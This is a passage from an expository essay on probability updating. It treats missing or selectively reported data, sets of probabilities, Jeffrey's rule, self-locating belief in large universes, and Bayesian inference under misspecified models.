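The same problem arises when data are missing. Grünwald and Halpern adapt an example in which researchers measure patients' blood pressure before and after a course of a new drug, and some patients drop out. A missing measurement doesn't exclude any result, so there are no worlds to cross out, and the researchers would treat dropouts as if they had responded like everyone else. This is correct only if patients were equally likely to drop out however the drug affected them. Statisticians then say the data are *missing at random*.

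Suppose a drug works for 100 of the 200 patients in a study. If 10 of these and 40 of the others drop out, leaving 90 successes and 60 failures, the drug seems to work for 60% of patients rather than 50%. It worked for only 20% of the dropouts. In a real study that Grünwald and Halpern mention, physicians judged that the drug being tested affected dropouts very differently from patients who stayed.

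The researchers can't discover the mistake by studying their records. If the drug had worked for 120 patients, and a quarter of each group had dropped out at random, they would have had the same 90 successes, 60 failures and 50 gaps. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that when there are finitely many worlds and reports, any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random. Sometimes, though, the two are compatible only if certain worlds have probability zero. For example, someone who saw which doors Monty opened, but never where the car was, could still claim that coarsening at random holds by assuming that the car is never behind the contestant's door.

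A missing report can be strong evidence. *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, describes a patient whose test result is missing and a doctor who concludes that the patient has a 99% chance of being healthy. Suppose the disease affects 1% of people and the test never makes mistakes. If the laboratory loses half of all positive results and 1% of negative ones, the probability that the patient has the disease is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 0.34. Selection can also act on observers, since a world with nobody in it produces no reports.

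### When nobody knows the process

The doctor may have no idea how results go missing. For such cases, De Cooman and Zaffalon make no assumption about the process. They consider every process that could have produced the report, update under each, and collect the resulting probabilities in a set. In Monty Hall, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so after door 3 opens, the probability of door 1 is between 0 and 1/2 and that of door 2 is between 1/2 and 1. If the contestant later learns something about the host, the intervals may shrink, but they will always stay within these bounds.

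The drawback is that the set may not determine what to do. De Cooman and Zaffalon count one action as strictly better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Switching is better than staying for every q except 1, where they tie, so the contestant has no strict preference. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that she should remain undecided, although she would switch if paid any amount, however small. That is very cautious, since switching can't lower her chance of winning.

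The set of possible probabilities can also be the same whatever the prior. If the host is free to open no door, then no position of the car forces him to open door 3. He might open it only when the car is behind door 1, or only when it is behind door 2. The probability that the car is behind door 1 can then be anywhere from 0 to 1, even if the prior was one in a million. Similarly, the doctor with the missing result began 99% sure that the patient was healthy and now can't say how likely that is, because the laboratory might lose only positive results. De Cooman and Zaffalon regard this as the correct consequence of her ignorance, and advise her to find out how results go missing. When nothing is known about the process that produces reports, they allow simple crossing out only if every remaining world would have had to produce the report that was received.

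An observation can therefore make an agent less certain whichever way it turns out. Before any door opens, door 1 has a probability of exactly 1/3. Afterwards it has an interval from 0 to 1/2, whichever door the host opened. This is called *dilation*, and it can lead an agent that judges actions by their worst-case expected result to make a plan it knows it will abandon. Suppose the contestant is such an agent and can pay 30 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the car is behind door 1. Before a door opens, she plans to buy it whatever the host does, because the expected profit is about 3 cents for every q. If he then opens door 3, she refuses the ticket because q might be 0, which would make it worthless. If he opens door 2, she refuses it because q might be 1, which would also make it worthless.

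Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals by imagining a bookie who chooses the probabilities to hurt the agent. If the bookie has to choose before the report arrives, it may be best for the agent to ignore the report, as the contestant's original plan did. If the bookie can choose afterwards, the agent should update every probability in the set. The agent therefore has to decide which kind of bookie to guard against.

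The conflict disappears if the set is *rectangular*, which roughly means that any posterior possible after one report can be combined with any posterior possible after another. The set in the Monty Hall problem is not rectangular, because door 1 has probability 0 after door 3 opens if q is 0, and after door 2 opens if q is 1, but no single q does both.

When a decision needs a single number, *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) chooses one by treating the update as a game. A quizmaster sees the true world and picks any true report. A contestant hears the report and assigns probabilities to the worlds, and a *loss function* penalizes her for assigning a low probability to the true world. She looks for the assignment that minimizes her average loss when the quizmaster chooses reports to make that loss as large as possible.

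Suppose the contestant in Monty Hall receives a penalty of −ln of the probability she gave to the true world. Her best answer is 1/3 for her own door and 2/3 for the other closed door. Her penalty is then about 1.10 when the car is behind her door and 0.41 when it isn't, which averages 0.64 for every q. If she always answered 1/2 for each door, her penalty would be 0.69 every time.

The other main example uses a fair die. Somebody rolls it out of sight and truthfully reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". After "1 to 4", crossing out 5 and 6 gives a probability of 1/4 that the roll was a 3. But suppose the reporter tosses a coin whenever both reports would be true. In 6,000 rolls, he then says "1 to 4" about 3,000 times, and about 500 of those rolls, or 1/6, are 3s. The worst-case rule also gives 1/6 to a 3 and to a 4, and 1/3 each to a 1 and a 2, and it needs no assumption about the coin.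 An agent that kept every possible reporting process could conclude only that the probability of a 3 was between 0 and 1/3.

The worst-case rule gives single probabilities that limit the average loss, but they needn't match any frequency. If q is really 0, the car is never behind door 1 when door 3 opens, yet the contestant still gives it a probability of 1/3. The rule also guards against a host who tries to be as uninformative as possible. Van Ommen and colleagues admit that people who send messages seldom try to do this, though a newspaper may want to sell copies and a company may want to look successful.

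A stranger consequence is that the answer can depend on the loss function. Van Ommen and colleagues consider a game with four doors, where the car has probability 1/3 of being behind each of doors 1 and 2 and 1/6 of being behind each of doors 3 and 4. The host reports either "1 or 2" or "2, 3 or 4". After "1 or 2", the best probability for door 2 is 1/3 under the logarithmic penalty and about 0.38 under a penalty based on squared errors. Neither number seems to be what the contestant should believe, since she would have to know how she would be scored before she could say where the car probably was. The problem doesn't arise in games like the original Monty Hall, where each report leaves two worlds open and many loss functions agree on one answer.

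### Observations that are themselves uncertain

So far the agent has always known which report it received. But a woman who is half asleep may hear a faint ringing and be unsure whether it is her own smoke alarm or a neighbour's telephone. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes her probability for E to α, her new probability for any other claim A should be

P_new(A) = α × P_old(A | E) + (1 − α) × P_old(A | not E)

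When there are more than two possibilities and exactly one is true, she adds up a term for each. If α is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

With the smoke alarm described earlier, the probability of fire is 0.324 if the alarm is sounding and about 0.0005 if it is silent. If the ringing leaves her 70% sure that her alarm is sounding, the probability of fire becomes 0.7 × 0.324 + 0.3 × 0.0005, or about 0.23.

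The rule takes P(A | E) and P(A | not E) from before the experience, so the experience must not have changed them. The ringing must affect her probability of fire only by changing her probability that the alarm is sounding. Grünwald and Halpern show that this requires a stricter version of coarsening at random, in which the experience is equally probable in all the worlds where the alarm sounds, and equally probable in all the worlds where it doesn't. Suppose instead that part of what she heard was crackling, and that the whole sound is three times as probable with a fire as without one, whether or not the alarm is sounding. If she is again 70% sure of the alarm, the probability of fire should be about 0.41 instead of 0.23.

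Some messages don't fit Jeffrey's rule because they don't give a probability for each of a set of exclusive possibilities. In van Fraassen's 1981 example, Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with two halves, Blue and Red, each with a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in Red's headquarters area, and then the radio goes dead.

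One popular method picks the new distribution that satisfies the message and has the smallest KL divergence D(new ‖ old). It agrees with Jeffrey's rule wherever that rule applies. Here it raises the probability of Blue from 0.5 to about 0.53, although the message seems irrelevant to whether she is in Blue. Like the prisoner, Judy could predict before the message arrived that any odds except 1 to 1 would raise this probability. In the sophisticated space that Grove and Halpern constructed for this problem in 1997, the probability of Blue stays at 0.5. Judy could hardly have constructed that space beforehand, because she would have had to foresee everything that headquarters might say.

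Jeffrey's rule is part of *radical probabilism*, the view that learning doesn't require certainty about anything. Jeffrey said it is "probabilities all the way down", in reply to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who had argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. The woman in bed can use Jeffrey's rule to adjust her other beliefs even if she can't describe what she heard and never assigned it a likelihood in advance.

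Critics of the rule include the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who dismissed it as an "ad hockery". One weakness is that the rule gives no reason for α to be 0.7. The right value depends on how often the alarm goes off as well as on the sound. On an ordinary night her alarm sounds with probability 0.029, so to become 70% sure that it is sounding, she must in effect have treated the faint ringing as about 77 times as probable with the alarm as without it. In a building where the alarm goes off every fifth night, the same sound with the same likelihood ratio should make her about 95% sure. If she used 0.7 in both buildings, Jeffrey's rule would spread the mistake to the rest of her beliefs with no sign of an error. If she can estimate how probable the ringing would be with and without the alarm, she can calculate α from Bayes' rule. Otherwise, α is just how confident she happened to be after hearing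 the noise.

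## Theories on which every observation is made somewhere

In the examples so far, we asked how probable it was that one known person would receive a particular report. A very large universe contains an enormous number of observers, some of them badly mistaken. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that this threatens to prevent any evidence from bearing on cosmological theories.

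Bostrom's argument starts from the fact that random processes can produce almost anything if they have enough chances. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off particles, which have a tiny probability of forming a human brain in any given state, such as that of somebody who has just read a thermometer. Molecules colliding in a gas cloud could also form such a brain. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes, as some leading theories imply, then every possible human experience occurs somewhere. He calls a universe large and random enough for this a Big World.

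The *cosmic microwave background* is faint radiation, left over from the early universe, that fills space. Astronomers have measured its temperature as about 2.7 K, or 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Two Big World theories might differ on this temperature, with one putting it at 2.7 K and the other at 3.1 K. If the 3.1 K theory is true, some observers will still read 2.7 K, because their instruments have failed or because they are stray brains with no instruments. The probability that somebody observes 2.7 K is therefore about 1 on both theories. Since the likelihoods are nearly equal, the measurement gives no reason to prefer either theory.

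This can also happen in a finite universe. Suppose the true temperature of the radiation is 3.1 K and a trillion observers measure it. Nearly all of them read it correctly, but each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of reading 2.7 K by mistake. About a thousand of them will read 2.7 K, and the probability that nobody does is about e^−1000.

Bostrom distinguishes this from the Duhem-Quine problem. An astronomer who blames a failed prediction on an undiscovered planet has to find the planet plausible. A defender of the 3.1 K theory needs no extra assumption, since her theory already implies that somebody reads 2.7 K. The argument also applies to every other science. In a Big World, somebody sees every patient in a trial recover after taking a useless drug, so the fact that somebody has seen such a trial is no evidence that the drug works.

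Assuming that our observations are accurate does not solve the problem. Suppose "observing 2.7 K" means that the radiation really is at 2.7 K where the observer is and that it caused her reading. This excludes the hallucinating brains, but random processes can produce surroundings as well as brains. Even on the 3.1 K theory, a Big World has places where the radiation happens to be at 2.7 K and an astronomer measures it with a working thermometer. "Somebody accurately observes 2.7 K" therefore also has a probability of about 1 on both theories. Bostrom allows that random processes may be unable to produce something as large as a supercluster of galaxies, but then the assumption would help only with observations of the very largest things.

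The assumption of accuracy also has exceptions that it does not explain. A patient in a detox unit who feels insects crawling under her skin should not trust the feeling if she knows that almost everyone in her situation is hallucinating. We need to explain why other people's illusions should worry her but not an astronomer.

### Reasoning as a random observer

Bostrom's solution is to describe the evidence more specifically. We know that *we* observe 2.7 K, not just that somebody does. This is *self-locating evidence*, which concerns who, where or when the observer is, and not only what the world contains.

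*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) gives an everyday example. You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms of a hotel. You can't remember whether you read that all but one of the rooms are red or that only one is, and you give each a probability of 1/2. You all choose rooms at random, and yours is red. Updating only on "somebody is in a red room" would leave these probabilities unchanged, because that was certain either way. But "I am in a red room" has a likelihood of 20/21 if the hotel is mostly red and 1/21 if it isn't, so the probability that the hotel is mostly red rises to 20/21.

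The friends chose their rooms at random, but nobody chose us at random from all the observers in the universe. Bostrom therefore needs a further principle, the *self-sampling assumption*. An observer should reason as if she were a random sample from her *reference class*, the set of observers among whom she locates herself. The assumption resembles the Principal Principle, but it matches confidence to a proportion of observers instead of a physical chance. For simplicity, Bostrom includes everybody who ever exists in the class and assumes their number is finite.

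He illustrates it with an otherwise empty world of three rooms. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates two observers with black beards and one with a white beard, and if it lands tails, one with a black beard and two with white beards. You know all this, look in a mirror and see a black beard. By the self-sampling assumption, the likelihood of this is 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so

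P(heads | I have a black beard) = (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

If your evidence were only that somebody has a black beard, which is true however the coin lands, the probability of heads would stay at 1/2. The radiation case works the same way. Nearly all astronomers read 2.7 K on one theory, but only one in a billion does on the other, so our reading of 2.7 K favours the 2.7 K theory by about a billion to one.

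### The choice of reference class

To get a likelihood from the self-sampling assumption, one must specify a reference class. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, writes this likelihood as |D| / |C|, where |D| is the number of observers with the agent's data and |C| is the size of the class. Suppose the 3.1 K theory also predicts that for every astronomer there are 999 intelligent sea creatures that never see the sky, while the 2.7 K theory predicts none. The reading then favours the 2.7 K theory by a billion to one if the class contains only astronomers, and by a trillion to one if it contains all intelligent creatures.

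The choice of reference class doesn't change the conclusion about the temperature, but it strongly affects some other conclusions. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If we apply the self-sampling assumption to all humans, the probability that you would have that position is 1 in 200 billion if 200 billion humans will ever live, and 1 in 200 trillion if 200 trillion will. Your position therefore favours early extinction by a thousand to one. Neal considers this *Doomsday Argument* absurd, mainly because the choice of a reference class expresses no belief about the world and so shouldn't affect what we believe about extinction.

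The *self-indication assumption* cancels the effect by treating the agent's existence as evidence that there are many observers. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by |C|, the size of the reference class. Since |C| × |D| / |C| = |D|, the reference class drops out, provided that it includes everybody who might have had the agent's data. But a theory with ten trillion intelligent species then starts out a trillion times as probable as an equally plausible theory with ten. Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher* would continue to believe it whatever experiments showed, because the chance of experimental error would always be greater than one in a trillion. In the radiation case, a 3.1 K theory could make up for its billion-to-one disadvantage just by describing a universe with a billion times as many observers.

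### Observers in the same subjective state

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) make the reference class as narrow as they can. A cosmological theory gives *third-person* probabilities, which describe the universe as somebody outside it would see it. An experimenter needs *first-person* probabilities, which describe what she should expect to see. To get from one to the other, the paper uses *observer-instants*, meaning observers at particular times. The *subjective state* of an observer-instant is everything the observer believes at that time about herself and her surroundings, true or false.

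Their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference tells her to calculate as if her current observer-instant were a random choice from all those in the same subjective state, in all the universes that the theory allows. If A is a claim about her and S is her subjective state, then

P(A | S) = Σ P(U) n(U, S, A) / Σ P(U) n(U, S)

Each sum runs over the possible universes U. P(U) is the third-person probability of a universe, n(U, S) is the number of observer-instants in it that are in state S, and n(U, S, A) is the number of those for which A is true.

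Suppose a theory gives universe 1 a probability of 1/3 and universe 2 a probability of 2/3. Universe 1 contains one person in state S, who will have a heart attack within a day. Universe 2 contains two people in state S, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. A person in state S should put her probability of having a heart attack within a day at (1/3 + 2/3) / (1/3 + 4/3), or 60%. She should also raise her probability for universe 2 from 2/3 to 4/5, because it contains more people who might be her.

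Azhar and colleagues derive this weighting from simpler assumptions. They consider two equally probable universes, one with a million observers in your state and one with a single observer. Somebody outside both universes numbers the observers in each. If she told you that you were number 1, each universe would contain one candidate, so you should think the two equally probable. But if you are in the larger universe, you are equally likely to have any of the million numbers. So before you learn your number, the larger universe is a million times as probable as the smaller one.

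They apply the weighting only to universes within a single theory, so a theory does not become more probable just by predicting more observers. A 3.1 K theory therefore gains nothing from a larger universe, and the reading still counts against it by a billion to one. But the result now depends heavily on whether two possibilities belong to one theory or to two. If a single theory predicts that a random event made the universe large or small with equal chances, a cosmologist should be almost certain that it is large. If one theory predicts a large universe and another a small one, and she gives each theory a probability of 1/2, her existence does not change those probabilities.

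The narrow reference class also brings back the problem of old evidence. An astronomer today believes the temperature is 2.7 K, so everyone in her subjective state believes it too, and the likelihood is 1 on both theories. Azhar and colleagues suggest imagining the state of knowledge before the measurement and updating from there. This restores the billion-to-one ratio, but she has to decide what priors would have been reasonable then without being influenced by what she has learned since.

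Their main argument for indifference is that it makes the most observers right. They borrow an example in which everyone at a conference wears a hat she can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If everyone bets that her hat is white, 80% win. If everyone guesses at random, only half win on average. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white would have made money.

### Boltzmann brains

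A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms by a random fluctuation instead of by evolution. According to the standard cosmological model, matter will thin out until the universe is almost empty, but empty space will keep a temperature equivalent to about 2 × 10^−34 electronvolts. The probability of a fluctuation with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is this temperature. For a brain with a mass of one kilogram, the exponent is about −3 × 10^69. But if this empty phase lasts forever, these brains will appear infinitely often and vastly outnumber the observers who evolved on planets.

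Some Boltzmann brains will have exactly your memories and thoughts. By the principle of indifference, you should then be almost certain that you are one of them, and you should expect your surroundings to dissolve within moments. If the theory is true, you can't rely on your memory that your surroundings lasted to refute it, because a Boltzmann brain could also form with a false memory of a stable world.

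Azhar and colleagues accept that no sound argument can show that a theory is false because it implies that most observers in your state are Boltzmann brains. Suppose one theory implies that everyone in your state is an ordinary observer, and a rival implies that only a tiny fraction q are. If each has a prior of 1/2, the probability that the rival is true and you are an ordinary observer is q/2, which is negligible. If the rival is true, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain with no reason to trust your physics. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the rival can never be a useful scientific theory, and so is not worth pursuing. The physicist Sean Carroll argued similarly that such theories are "cognitively unstable", meaning that they can't be both true and justifiably believed.

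This is a reason to stop working on the rival theory but not evidence against it, since each theory still has probability 1/2. Someone who wants to know whether she is a Boltzmann brain learns only that, if she is, she can't find out by doing physics.

### Whether we are typical

All these proposals treat us as typical of some class of observers. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, had called this the *selection fallacy*, because no random process selected us. Suppose one theory predicts a huge population of intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter and another predicts none. It would be absurd to reject the first theory only because it makes humans atypical of intelligent life in the solar system. If being human were a random draw, two human authors would count as two draws, and together they would have stronger evidence against the first theory than one author would.

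Azhar and colleagues agree that the conclusion is absurd but deny that they are committed to it, because Jovians would not share our subjective state. They change the story so that the "Jovians" are people with an undetectable gene. On one theory, a thousand people have the gene for every one who doesn't, and on the other, nobody has it. If you catch a rare disease and react to the treatment in a way that only people without the gene can, the reaction has a likelihood of 1/1001 on the first theory and 1 on the second. It seems right to count this heavily against the first theory, as a doctor would.

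Hartle and Srednicki compared theories by the probability that our data exist at least once. In their example, the universe passes through N cycles, each either red or blue, which could stand for two temperatures of the background radiation. Observers exist in any given cycle with probability p. If a theory says that R of the cycles are red, the likelihood that somebody sees red is

P(somebody sees red) = 1 − (1 − p)^R

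Suppose there are 100 cycles. On one theory they are all red, and on another only ten are. If p is 0.0001, the likelihoods are about 0.01 and 0.001, and with equal priors the probability of the all-red theory rises to 0.91. If p is 0.5, both likelihoods are almost 1, and the probability rises only to 0.5002. So the more common observers are, the less a person learns from an observation. Hartle and Srednicki accepted this and its consequence that, in a large enough universe, we cannot use our reading of 2.7 K to distinguish the two temperature theories.

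The physicist Don Page replied in *Typicality Defended* (2007) that a theory should give the possible observations probabilities that add up to 1. In a Big World, "somebody reads 2.7 K" and "somebody reads 3.1 K" each have a probability of about 1, so their probabilities add up to about 2. "We read 2.7 K" and "we read 3.1 K" exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Page argues that once a theory gives probabilities to statements like these last two, we don't need a separate assumption of typicality, because the likelihoods already reflect how typical we are.

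Srednicki and Hartle changed their approach in 2010. According to Azhar and colleagues, they conceded that their earlier method could not discriminate between theories in a very large universe, and proposed testing *frameworks* instead. A framework combines a theory with a *xerographic distribution*, which gives, for each observer who shares our data, the probability that we are that observer. Typicality is then one assumption among many, and Bayes' rule can compare it with the others. Azhar took this approach at first. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) found that if both the theory and the distribution can vary, the framework with the highest likelihood is not always one in which we are typical. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) added that different assumptions about typicality and the reference class can lead to the same predictions, so observations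 can't distinguish between them.

In 2026 Azhar and colleagues objected that frameworks make it too easy to save a theory. The 3.1 K theory can give 2.7 K a likelihood of almost 1 if we add a distribution that puts us among the rare observers who read 2.7 K. In an ordinary laboratory, nobody would rescue a theory by supposing that the experimenters were bound to get unrepresentative readings. The harm depends on the priors. Suppose there are 100 possible readings, and we give a prior of 1/2 to our being typical and divide the other 1/2 equally among 100 distributions, each of which makes us observers who always get a different reading from the 100. The likelihood of 2.7 K is then about 0.505 on the 2.7 K theory and 0.005 on the 3.1 K theory. The measurement still favours the 2.7 K theory by about 100 to 1, but more measurements will hardly increase this, because the distribution that saved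 the 3.1 K theory also predicts that we will go on reading 2.7 K.

### Conditioning on everything except who you are

Neal tries to avoid both typicality and reference classes with *full non-indexical conditioning*, which uses only the fact that somebody with all of the agent's memories exists. In the hotel, you know that somebody in a red room has your exact tastes, childhood and view from the window. That is about 20 times as probable if 20 rooms are red as if only one is, so you get the right answer without using the word "I". When exact duplicates are improbable, the method agrees with the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions combined.

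It also works for the radiation if the universe isn't too large. Suppose each observer has a 10^−30 chance of having your memories up to the measurement. Among a trillion observers, the probability that somebody has those memories and then reads 2.7 K is about 10^−18 on the 2.7 K theory and 10^−27 on the 3.1 K theory, so the ratio is again a billion. But among 10^50 observers, there would almost certainly be such a person on either theory, and the ratio would be 1.

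Neal responds by considering only universes too small to be likely to contain exact duplicates, and he warns against drawing conclusions from fantastic assumptions. Dorr and Arntzenius call it "patently unreasonable" to ignore larger universes, since cosmologists take them seriously. They add that Neal's method makes a theory more probable if it predicts more observers, because somebody with your memories is then more likely to exist. The method therefore leads an agent to favour the theories that the agent's observations can't distinguish.

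### Whether any answer is rationally required

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that there is a correct way to assign probabilities to which of several identical observers one is. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wakes without a clock may wonder what time it is, but in each possible world she wakes at only one time, and ordinary facts about sleep determine how probable each time is. Adlam calls this uncertainty *superficially* self-locating. Suppose instead that Dr Evil learns he has a perfect duplicate, with all his memories. He may know every physical fact about both and still not know which he is. This uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, and no physical process determined which of the two he is.

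Adlam argues that for pure self-location, any probabilities that add up to 1 are rationally permissible. She thinks bets don't settle which probabilities are right, because the ones that lead to the best bets depend on what the bettor wants. Betting on the more common hat colour is best if the aim is for as many people as possible to win. But if Dr Evil cares only about what happens to the original, he may as well act as if he were certain that he is the original.

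Suppose someone makes five identical clones and puts them in rooms numbered by order of creation. A random process also assigns each clone a second number from 1 to 5. Azhar and colleagues, who propose this thought experiment, argue that a clone should give each possible room number a probability of 1/5, just as he does with his random number, because there is no relevant physical difference between the two. But they do differ, because the random process gives each clone a 1/5 chance of any particular random number whichever room he is in. His probability for that number is therefore 1/5 whatever he believes about his room. No such process supports the 1/5 for his room number. Still, he has no reason to favour one room, and it is hard to see why he would choose any other probability.

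On Adlam's view, the radiation measurement remains good evidence as long as only one observer has the astronomer's exact memories. Whether she will misread the temperature is then an ordinary question, and the probability that she will is one in a billion on the 3.1 K theory. If the universe contains many exact duplicates of her, some of whom will read 2.7 K and others 3.1 K, she faces the purely self-locating question of which one she is. She may then believe the 3.1 K theory and assign any probability she likes to being one of the rare duplicates who read 2.7 K. A reading of 2.7 K would be evidence against the theory only if she had chosen to treat herself as typical.

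## What a fixed wrong likelihood does as data accumulate

An astronomer who knows how to treat her duplicates still relies on a figure for how often thermometers fail, and that figure may be wrong. More data may not correct the error, because a likelihood enters the calculation with every observation, and an agent that has it wrong repeats the mistake each time. A bad prior enters only once, so enough independent evidence will outweigh it. A model is *misspecified* if none of its likelihoods matches how the data arise.

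### The closest available model

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and gives each a prior of 1/2. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so after h heads and t tails the odds are 4^(h − t). In fact the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. After 100 tosses there will be about 60 heads and 40 tails, and the odds in favour of 0.8 will be 4^20, or about a trillion to one. The agent will then pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads, and lose 15 cents on average. After more tosses it will be even more confident that the ticket is worth buying at that price.

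The KL divergences show why. Measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, D(0.6 ‖ 0.8) is about 0.105 and D(0.6 ‖ 0.2) is about 0.382. The log odds grow on average by the difference, 0.277 per toss. The same holds for any two models A and B of independent observations, provided the divergences are finite. By the law of large numbers,

(1/n) ln [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] → D(truth ‖ B) − D(truth ‖ A)

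The posterior converges on the model with the smaller divergence, however large that divergence is. Predicting with 0.8 instead of 0.6 adds an average of 0.105 nats per toss to the agent's loss, but this has no effect on the posterior, because Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other. The error does show up in P(o), the overall probability of the data. An agent that is sure of 0.8 should expect an average loss of 0.50 nats per toss, but its actual average loss is 0.78. However, Bayes' rule uses P(o) only to rescale the posteriors.

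Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to the models with the smallest divergence from the truth, a set he called the *asymptotic carrier*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to models that no finite list of parameters can describe, such as all the smooth curves that might run through some data. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the smallest divergence is finite, that the prior puts enough probability near the closest model, and that the whole set of models is not too complex, in a sense they define precisely. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler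 proof and examples where it is not enough for the prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the closest model. None of these results requires the closest model to be a good approximation to the truth.

A wrong likelihood is sometimes good enough to learn what one cares about. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors can still find the right curve when the errors aren't normal.

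The closest model by KL divergence is not always the one that looks closest. Suppose a smoke alarm gives a false alarm on 10% of nights, and its owner considers only 1% and 30%. Although 1% is numerically closer to 10%, its divergence is 0.144 and that of 30% is 0.116, so she will end up certain of 30%. KL divergence is large when a model assigns a very low probability to something that isn't rare.

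### Models that are equally wrong

If the coin is actually fair, 0.2 and 0.8 have the same divergence, about 0.223, but the posterior usually moves far from 1/2. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which makes the agent 4^10, or about a million, times as confident in one bias as in the other. Chance determines which bias it favors. Its posterior for 0.8 will be between 1% and 99% only if there are 49, 50 or 51 heads, which has a probability of about 24%. After 10,000 tosses, the probability of such a close result is only 2.4%, and the typical odds are about 10^60 to one. The agent is then almost certain that the coin is biased, even though the proportion of heads is very close to 1/2, which is excellent evidence that the coin is fair.

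The agent will also keep changing its mind. If the tosses continue forever, the lead will switch between heads and tails infinitely often, so the agent will sometimes be nearly certain of 0.2 and sometimes nearly certain of 0.8. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges in any sense over the asymptotic carrier. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, without assuming that the model is correct.

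The agent goes wrong because it left out the likelihood for a fair coin. If it had given a fair coin a prior probability of even one in a million, then after 55 heads and 45 tails a fair coin would already be about ten times as probable as a bias of 0.8.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If the coin's true bias is 0.51, then 0.8 is slightly less wrong than 0.2, and the agent will eventually become confident in 0.8. Yet after 100 tosses there is a 31% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of 0.2, and after 10,000 tosses the chance is still about 2%. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) describes this pattern of overconfidence before reliability. The paper suggests that comparing models that are about equally wrong is a major reason why biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees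 from DNA get implausibly high probabilities for particular trees.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

An agent can have the right likelihood for each observation and still have the wrong likelihood for all of them together. Suppose a neighbour says she smells smoke, which is three times as probable if there is a fire as if there isn't. Nine other people then just repeat what she said, so their reports add no evidence. An agent who treats the ten reports as independent multiplies the odds of fire by 3^10, or 59,049, instead of by 3. If the probability of fire was 1% at first, the agent will now put it at 99.8%, when it should be about 3%.

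If people repeated every report equally often, the agent would be far too confident but would still tend towards the truth. If they repeat some reports more than others, it can become confident of something false. Suppose a quarter of neighbours report smoke when there is no fire, and three-quarters do when there is one. Each report of smoke then multiplies the odds of fire by 3, and each all-clear divides them by 3. Out of 100 neighbours on a night with no fire, about 25 report smoke and 75 don't, so the odds should fall by a factor of 3^50. But if each report of smoke reaches the agent five times and each all-clear reaches it once, the agent counts 125 reports of smoke against 75 all-clears, and the odds rise by a factor of 3^50. Asking more neighbours would make the agent more certain that there is a fire, even though there isn't one.

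### Likelihoods of zero

A likelihood wrongly set to zero can permanently rule out a true hypothesis. Suppose a woman believes that her alarm never sounds unless there is a fire. When it sounds, the probability of "no fire" falls to zero. Even if she checks every room and finds nothing, she remains certain that there is a fire, as long as she thinks there is some chance of finding nothing during one. If she thinks there is no such chance, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no answer. If she had allowed for one false alarm in a million nights, she could have changed her mind after finding nothing.

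More data can make an agent's predictions worse. Suppose it rains on 999 days out of 1,000 in some town, and an agent considers two models, one that gives rain a probability of 1 and another that gives it 1/2. After 500 wet days, the first is 2^500 times as probable as the second. Then a single dry day rules out the first model, and the agent expects half of all days to be dry from then on. This agrees with Berk's result, since the first model has an infinite divergence and the second has a divergence of only 0.685. If the first model had given dry days one chance in 10,000, its divergence would have been about 0.0014, and the agent would have come to strongly favor it.

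### Intervals with the wrong width

A 95% *credible interval* is a range of values that contains an unknown quantity with 95% posterior probability. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, then with enough data such intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. This frequency is the interval's *coverage*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is misspecified, the coverage can differ from 95% even with large amounts of data.

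In one example, a model assumes that measurements are normally distributed around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. The real measurements are normally distributed, but their standard deviation is σ. The posterior still settles on the true mean, so the model's mistake doesn't bias the answer. But the model's 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the average of n measurements, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16% of the time. If σ is 1/2, the interval is wider than it needs to be and contains the true mean 99.99% of the time. More measurements don't change these percentages, because the interval's width and the typical error of the average both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

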